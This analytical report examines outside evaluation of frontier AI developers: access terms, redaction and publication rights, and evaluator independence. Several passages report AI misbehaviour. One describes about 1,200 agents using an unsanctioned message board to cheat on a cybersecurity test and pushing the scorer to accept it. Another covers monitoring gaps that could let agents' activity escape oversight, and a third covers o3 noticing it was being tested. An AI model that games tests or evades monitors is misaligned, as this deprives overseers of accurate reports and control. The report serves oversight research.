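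OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

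The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and it may be unable to describe a serious breach without revealing more. It had also tolerated open criticism. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the researchers said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, OpenAI should be able to tell them privately which exchange broke which rule.

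Wang said that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, and then too it was unclear what they had leaked, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because companies also dismiss people for genuine leaks.

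Whatever OpenAI's motive was, its silence about the details could discourage other staff from talking to METR. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong have good reason to say as little as possible, and an outside evaluator relies on people like him to find out which records exist. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and Safety and Security Committee, among others. An internal auditor could have read the messages in confidence, compared them with the written policy and with how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, and told the committee whether the evidence supported the company's explanation. OpenAI's statement doesn't say who carried out its investigation, and if the managers who dismissed the three also ran it, they were reviewing their own decision.

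### A shared interest in the launch

Self-review within a team is fairly easy to fix. An auditor who had not designed Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 could have asked why the company followed up only the worrying answers, and would not have needed to know how to train a model. The same auditor could have checked whether the testers set their pass marks before they saw the scores.

An interest that the whole company shares is much harder to remove. An internal auditor who reports to the board still draws a salary from the developer, probably owns some of its shares and knows that a rival is about to launch. The directors may also want the developer's own model released. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's business after the 2025 restructuring, so the money for its charitable work depends largely on the company's success. Anthropic set up its trust to avoid this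 kind of conflict. An auditor of their own could tell the trustees more about Anthropic's models, but they still couldn't stop an ordinary release.

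## What outside evaluators may see, ask and publish

Outside evaluators don't answer to the developer's managers, but they can examine only what those managers let them see. They usually get access to a model that is nearly ready for release, and much more rarely to the company's code, records and staff.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. Confirmation means checking a result the company has already reached, robustness means testing whether the result holds under a different method, and supplementation means adding skills or tests the company lacks. An evaluator with fairly shallow access can supplement a company's work, but confirming a result is harder because the evaluator needs to see what the company saw.

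### From a finished model to the company's own records

In most outside evaluations, the developer lets the evaluator send requests to a model through an API, the kind of interface that business customers use. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test the model's ability to work autonomously for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI describes such tests as a supplement to the evaluations under its safety framework. Outside teams therefore do part of the testing, but OpenAI still sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, chooses the response and checks its own compliance.

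Evaluators don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that had no company involvement. An evaluator needs an invitation to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Tests through an interface may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings.

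Tests of a finished model may also fail to reveal what happened during its training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), gives the example of OpenAI's o3. During one stage of training, the rate at which o3 remarked that it might be being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who saw only the final version would have missed the rise. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues that outsiders should therefore also examine intermediate versions, training tasks and reward signals. It is especially worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

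Some developers also give evaluators versions of a model without its safeguards. METR and SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, have both received such versions. Without refusals, they can try elicitation methods that the company didn't. This makes testing more robust and lets outsiders do more of it, though the developer still chooses which version to provide and when. It also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole the evaluator's login details might get a dangerous model with no filters.

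An outside reviewer of a company's risk report takes over part of the job of interpreting the evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report, for example, METR publicly disputed how the company had summarised its staff survey. Such a review provides only limited confirmation, because the company collects most of the evidence and decides what to include. A reviewer will therefore find weak reasoning more easily than missing facts.

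METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than one forthcoming product, so it could cover models the company had no plans to release. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, but they did not have to approve the public report itself.

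Charnock and colleagues call the deepest form of access an embedded assessment. Evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They can compare the company's written policies with what its staff actually do. For example, they can find out whether staff ignored an alarm, which a tester using an API can't. Outsiders therefore do part of the checking, but the company still writes the thresholds and chooses the response.

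Working on site also addresses much of the security objection to deep access. An evaluator using the developer's laptop doesn't expose sensitive systems to the weaknesses of another organisation's network. European Central Bank inspectors work similarly, in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. But evaluators on site overhear conversations and notice things outside their assignment, so the developer has less control over what they learn.

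### The first assessments from the inside

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking a subset of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have let some agents' activity escape monitoring. METR thought some of these weaknesses would not have been at all obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working from outside the company would have been unlikely to find them.

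Anthropic deserves credit for fixing one bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up, and one person could examine only part of the monitoring.

The second assessment followed the Hugging Face breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They tried to form their own understanding of how the agents had behaved, so the main purpose was confirmation.

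Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the report, that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on the entire cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. The investigators found that wanting to understand the scorer was one of the agents' main motives.

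OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, so the report does not establish whether agents had done similar things in June. The investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and later agreed to two more. According to Reuters, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

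The three investigators also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later admitted that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More human readers and direct access to the data would have helped. The investigators still stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

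METR and Redwood ran another pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, which CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* described in October. Each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone from OpenAI accompanied them, and the laptops they used never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

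OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed beforehand to this arrangement and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose which redactions OpenAI had made. In the Hugging Face report, by contrast, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. Readers therefore know how much the redactions affected the account of the breach, but not the account of OpenAI's monitoring.

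### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not other companies did the same. The evaluators would have continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that they could observe training and speak with staff. On 12 September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

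Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but nothing on how to conduct it. In October, Anthropic was still working out what its first named evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, could see and publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", based on what each evaluation needed. Apollo published the most detailed terms. Altman had offered to match Anthropic, so Amodei's pledge is a fair standard for comparison.

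| | Amodei's pledge for Anthropic, September | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Access to employees broadly like that of internal risk assessors | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo may suggest others |
| Systems | Tools and permissions like those of internal risk assessors | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months, with a team of six |
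| Grounds for redaction | Security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other parties' confidences | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Unfavourable findings | Not in themselves a reason to redact | Not in themselves a reason to redact |

Apollo will examine whether models might covertly subvert their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can read relevant code and data, see the rewards and reasoning from training runs, and question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security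 risk or would expose intellectual property.

An API would give Apollo much less access than this. But if a different model seemed suspicious, an employee could look into it, whereas Apollo would first have to persuade OpenAI to widen the agreement.

The other three agreements vary a good deal. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run and have access to transcripts, monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted evaluators to have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee has. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

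Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. This provides a useful check on the company's testing. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it supplements OpenAI's own work and moves little of the checking outside the company.

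### What staff may tell an assessor

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can confirm the gap and publish it, subject to redaction. If the logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo must ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo could not confirm something, but they might not know that it concerned a monitor.

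The rule has a reasonable purpose. The engineer may have confused a planned test with a real interruption, and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumors as fact. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to answer. However, the rule gives OpenAI a say over evidence when no document supports it, and staff are most useful to an evaluator when they know things nobody has written down.

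Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. After the October dismissals, an employee with a serious concern might well say nothing. OpenAI needs some limit on casual disclosures, since an assessor may learn secrets unrelated to safety. A confidential channel to someone outside the project's management could provide that limit without alerting the managers whose work the employee wants to criticise.

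In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the agreements as very narrow. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they investigated.

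OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and use an established process to obtain statements about what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

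The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, and OpenAI chose four credible organisations voluntarily. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for both. The lack of standards is a weaker defence of the particular restrictions, because Altman had already set a standard when he offered employee-like access, and an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept the September pledge, though it could in a later phase.

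### Removing a secret and approving a finding

In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking it on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

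Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operated and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

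A right to redact secrets and a right to approve findings can have very different effects. For example, suppose evaluators find that a company's monitors missed 12% of its agents' work in one month because of a fault in a particular program. With a right to redact, the company could remove the program's name and the nature of the fault, but readers would still learn about the 12%. With a right to approve, it could block the report until the evaluators removed the whole finding.

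A right to comment would let Anthropic correct mistakes by new firms, including wrong claims about dangerous flaws, which could cause real damage. A right to redact would protect its secrets. A right of approval would also let Anthropic block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. Anthropic might never do so, but readers of a favourable report couldn't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

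Redaction can also give the company power to approve the report if it defines secrets broadly. In the same example, it might argue that the 12% figure reveals how many agents it runs. The evaluators could then publish only that monitoring "had gaps", which would also be true if the monitors had missed 0.1%. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. One contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

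Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact and would have evaluators state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. This keeps readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a complete one, though it doesn't restore the missing evidence. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which let a company withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes its findings. In one version, the public would then learn only the purpose and dates of the work. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it effectively gives the developer a right to approve the whole report.

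Evaluators may also soften a report even when no contract clause requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The admission was unusually candid, and the worry was reasonable, because a report that deterred every other developer could leave the public knowing less. Evaluators will have the same worry in every voluntary assessment, however good the contract is.

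More than 200 researchers signed an open letter from evaluators that set out minimum conditions for embedded work, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Companies mainly fear that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. The bar on simultaneous work seems less harmful to an assessment, because an employee is unlikely to speak freely about a manager's decision with a company observer in the room.

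### When evaluators come and whom they tell

The timing of an assessment affects what the evaluators find. A company that chooses when to invite them may pick a time when it expects a good result. Fixed dates prevent this but give staff time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues also consider assessments that follow an event such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, but often only the company will know that it has happened. Unannounced visits would give a more accurate picture, and they are normal in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. An AI developer would find them awkward because evaluators need vetting, laptops and supervision before they can start.

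The paper prefers that evaluators be present continuously, so that they can notice changes as they happen and test whether a repair has worked. METR and Redwood had not tested any repairs when they described their pilot at OpenAI. The few qualified organisations don't have enough staff for continuous work, so the paper accepts periodic visits as a temporary substitute, each lasting until the evaluators have answered their questions. A fixed period can be too short. In the Hugging Face investigation, the original two days would have ended before the better transcripts arrived.

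The options for publication are complete secrecy, a bare statement that the assessment took place, a summary of its findings, or a detailed report with methods and evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the others. This would make it embarrassing to ignore a serious finding, but the developer could still do so.

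An evaluator with an urgent finding needs someone to tell before the next report. The paper proposes that evaluators first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This is quick, but at Anthropic an evaluator might have to report a bad release decision to one of the two people who made it. The paper acknowledges that such an employee may have reasons to play down a difficult finding.

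The next step is the board or another oversight body. An evaluator who convinced OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could indirectly stop a release, but one who convinced Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ordinarily could not.

In the most serious cases, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, which might have the power to investigate or order changes. Charnock and colleagues would add this option later, because developers may refuse voluntary assessments that could lead to a report to the authorities. They also propose protecting individual evaluators who report serious dangers, even if no reporting route has been agreed. Without that protection, a confidentiality agreement could leave an evaluator with no safe way to warn anyone outside the company.

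Evaluators can test a model, criticise the company's reasoning and warn people with more power, but none of these arrangements lets them make decisions about the model, such as declaring a threshold crossed, stopping a training run or delaying a launch. In American meat production, by contrast, nobody may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. If METR stopped evaluating OpenAI's models, the company would lose some public credibility, but it could carry on training.

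There are sensible reasons not to give a private evaluator a veto. A few people at a small non-profit would be deciding on products worth billions of dollars, under intense pressure and without a public mandate. And while the arrangement remained voluntary, a developer that disliked the decision could end the agreement or choose a more agreeable evaluator next time.

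## Tests of an evaluator's independence

An outside evaluator is useful only if it notices dangers that the developer has missed. If each of them misses 20% of dangers, both will miss 4% if their errors are unrelated and 20% if their errors coincide. Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, and a short formula gives the chance that both miss a danger:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's chance of missing the danger, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. If p is 20% and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both miss the danger is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The chance would be the same if the evaluator copied the developer's conclusion half the time and judged independently the other half. Copying would contribute half of 20% and independent judgement half of 4%, for a total of 12%.

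Adding more evaluators of the same kind doesn't help much. If they all copy the developer on the same half of the dangers, a second evaluator lowers the share of dangers that everyone misses only from 12% to 10.4%, and no panel, however large, can get it below 10%. A single evaluator who is worse at the job can do better if their errors are unrelated to the developer's. One who misses 40% of dangers would bring the share down to 8%.

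The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and all these sums assume that somebody acts whenever either party reports a danger.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

An evaluator is less independent if it relies on the developer's methods. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check how a developer applied its own framework from those that apply independent methods. The first kind can reveal mistakes in the developer's work, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to find.

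Shared training and shared information have a similar effect. For example, METR relied partly on OpenAI's own scores when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. If those scores had been wrong, METR would have repeated the error, however honest its staff were.

Incentives are the remaining cause. An evaluator that hopes for another contract shares some of the developer's reasons to interpret a borderline result favourably. Most independence rules deal with incentives but do little about the other causes.

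### How auditors protect their independence

Financial auditors have spent decades writing rules about incentives. The international code of ethics for accountants groups threats to independence into five categories, all of which apply to AI evaluation.

A self-interest threat arises when auditors stand to gain from a particular result, perhaps because they own the client's shares or earn other fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluator would face a self-review threat if it had helped design a developer's biology tests the year before. An advocacy threat comes from promoting the client, such as by helping to sell its products. A familiarity threat comes from sympathy between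 people who have worked together for years or are related. Intimidation includes threats to sue or replace the auditor, and an AI developer could also threaten to withdraw an evaluator's access.

The remedies vary with the threat. American rules bar the auditor of a listed company from owning its shares, keeping its books or accepting a fee that depends on the findings. Mainly to limit familiarity, the lead partner must hand over the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. The audit firm is disqualified if someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief before a one-year cooling-off period ends. At least once a year, the auditor must also disclose in writing, to the directors who oversee the audit, any relationship that might reasonably be thought to affect its independence.

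None of this fully removes intimidation, because a new lead partner will want to keep the client as much as the old one did.

Auditors must also appear independent to an informed outsider. METR applies a similar test to its own staff, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test because it doesn't depend on whether evaluators feel biased, and they are poorly placed to judge their own bias.

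### AEF-1 on ownership and money

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard for AI evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes with a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt the standard.

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the group. It is also one of the organisations OpenAI chose as embedded assessors in November. Evaluators have therefore written the test of their own independence and complete the checklist themselves, much as developers write and apply their own thresholds. Both have a good justification, which is that few other people know the subject well enough.

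Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out an evaluator that is the developer's subsidiary. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that a competitor could still control the evaluator, and the requirement does refer only to the provider of the system under evaluation. He also acknowledges that section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds in it.

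His example is Goodfire, another of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue its work. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's money might make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, but readers would want to know about either bias. Two American heart associations have a sensible rule for similar cases. Members of their guideline panels who have ties to a company with a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

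Section 2.2 also applies to payment, but only where the payment gives a developer control over the evaluator. An ordinary fee would probably not breach it. A small evaluator that earned 80% of its income from one developer would be a harder case, because the developer could put it out of business by cancelling a contract.

Donors pose a less direct problem. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 does not prevent this, because a shareholder in the developer does not count as the developer. His first essay maps such ties across the group's membership. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview Philanthropy. Much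 of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman doubts that the same arrangement would reassure anyone if the companies were BP and Shell, even with a charity between them and their evaluators.

The comparison is a fair test of whether evaluators appear independent. It is weaker evidence of bias towards the companies, because many of these donors give money out of fear of what AI might do. Their grants may encourage evaluators to be alarmed, while their shares encourage the opposite. Common funding also tends to produce shared errors. If the same few donors support most evaluators, those evaluators may all look for the dangers that worry the donors and neglect the same other dangers.

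Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is criticising the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it. That answer works for independence in appearance, but whether someone still owns the shares matters a good deal for independence in fact.

### AEF-1 on jobs, relatives and future access

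One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator could truthfully answer no if a team member had left the developer last month, had just finished consulting for it or was considering a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman is right that this is a large gap. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

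He gives three examples. During the assessment that METR published in November, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but his recent job at OpenAI is not listed in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

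The talks with Anthropic are the most worrying of these, because Anthropic controlled a reward it had not yet given. An accounting firm would normally take someone in that position off the audit. But METR itself told readers about the talks, in the disclosures Bak-Coleman relies on, even though it could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also includes a general requirement that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A sensible reading of this covers job discussions and recent employment, so Bak-Coleman's complaint applies more strongly to the checklist than to the standard as a whole. Still, a general duty is much easier to overlook than a direct question, as the missing entry in the Frontier Risk Report suggests. Adding "or in the past four years, or in discussions about future work" to the checklist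 question would fix most of the problem.

According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt on the checklist would catch the family conflicts in the following hypothetical case. A man starts an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to found an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. While her brother is evaluating the company, the sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The general duty should catch several of these conflicts, if the evaluator admits to himself that his sister's shares are relevant.

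In the same story, the evaluator fears that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the leverage that developers have through future access, and better disclosure wouldn't help much, because every evaluator who needs a developer's permission has this conflict. Removing the conflict would require guaranteed access that the developer could not withdraw because of an unwelcome finding.

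People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1, and he wrote his second essay in reply. He also faults the standard for leaving out existing research on conflicts of interest. Almost all of its 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the group's own work. This probably explains why the standard has no question about recent jobs, which he says is in every conflict-of-interest policy he has read.

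### The evaluators' letter and the European scoring plan

The evaluators have since asked for more than AEF-1's minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, sets out five conditions for embedded work and cites AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise such terms.

The condition on independence is stricter than section 2.2 of AEF-1 in an important respect. Embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, and those companies should not own them, govern them or pay them according to their findings. Because the condition applies to frontier companies in general, it also covers control by a competitor of the company being evaluated. An ordinary fee for the evaluation is still acceptable.

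The signatories also want each developer to host several organisations with different expertise, and to let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This is the only one of the five conditions aimed mainly at errors that evaluators share. Disagreements are useful evidence, because evaluators who always agree may be accurate or may be making the same mistakes.

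The letter allows developers to redact material from publication only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These terms would still permit a lot of secrecy. The letter also calls for evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered contact with the board. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions in November. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up.

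Those reasons fit the grounds in the letter fairly well. But Mowshowitz quotes METR's warning that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. For its earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. An evaluator can form a judgement independently and still be unable to show the public why it is right. The letter's time limit would help, but McCandlish gave no date for restoring the material.

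The remaining conditions are that evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and the same access as the developer's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. The letter does not mention a right to be invited back, so it only partly answers Bak-Coleman's point about future access. Refusing to renew an agreement because of an unflattering report would surely count as retaliation, but a developer could nearly always give another reason.

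Neither AEF-1 nor the letter involves an outside body that decides whether an evaluator passes. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, is working on a system for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on it in October. Evaluators would be scored on both qualifications and independence, and should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The participants were positive overall but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

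Unlike a yes-or-no checklist, a score can show that a joint business is a stronger financial tie than a small grant. But it could hide a serious problem if a high mark for expertise could offset a low one for independence. Setting a minimum for each would prevent that. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change, so evaluators can't yet treat it as a rule.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

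On the day the evaluators published their letter, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes testing models and safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

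Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

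METR, by contrast, has assessed the same developer on very different terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded through donations. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use.

| Test | Accenture and Faculty | METR |
|---|---|---|
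| Other business with Anthropic | A joint business group that promotes Claude | No paid risk assessments, but free access and tokens |
| Ties to competitors | A similar partnership with OpenAI | Free access and tokens from OpenAI and others |
| Who pays for the work | Anthropic, directly | Donors |
| Control over reports | Not settled as of October 2026 | Anthropic could edit one summary, subject to METR's approval, and redacted the November report |
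| Anthropic's stated reasons | Urgency, and Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI | An independent outside view of the pace of progress at Anthropic |

Accenture clearly fails the letter's test on other commercial business. It earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude's safeguards were poor could hurt those sales. This creates a self-interest threat and an advocacy threat. There may also be a self-review threat. If Accenture has told clients that Claude is safe enough for their purposes, a damaging finding by Faculty would call that advice into question.

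Accenture would probably pass AEF-1's narrower rule about control. Anthropic doesn't own it, and even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal parts over five years, each year's payment would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A small non-profit could depend much more on a single client. But a firm's size doesn't fully protect its independence. Enron paid Arthur Andersen less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the partners on the account still had a great deal to lose.

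Anthropic was open about paying for the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company cited the "importance and urgency of this work" and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. No such funding was available in September, and waiting for it would have delayed the commitment. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that would use their own money.

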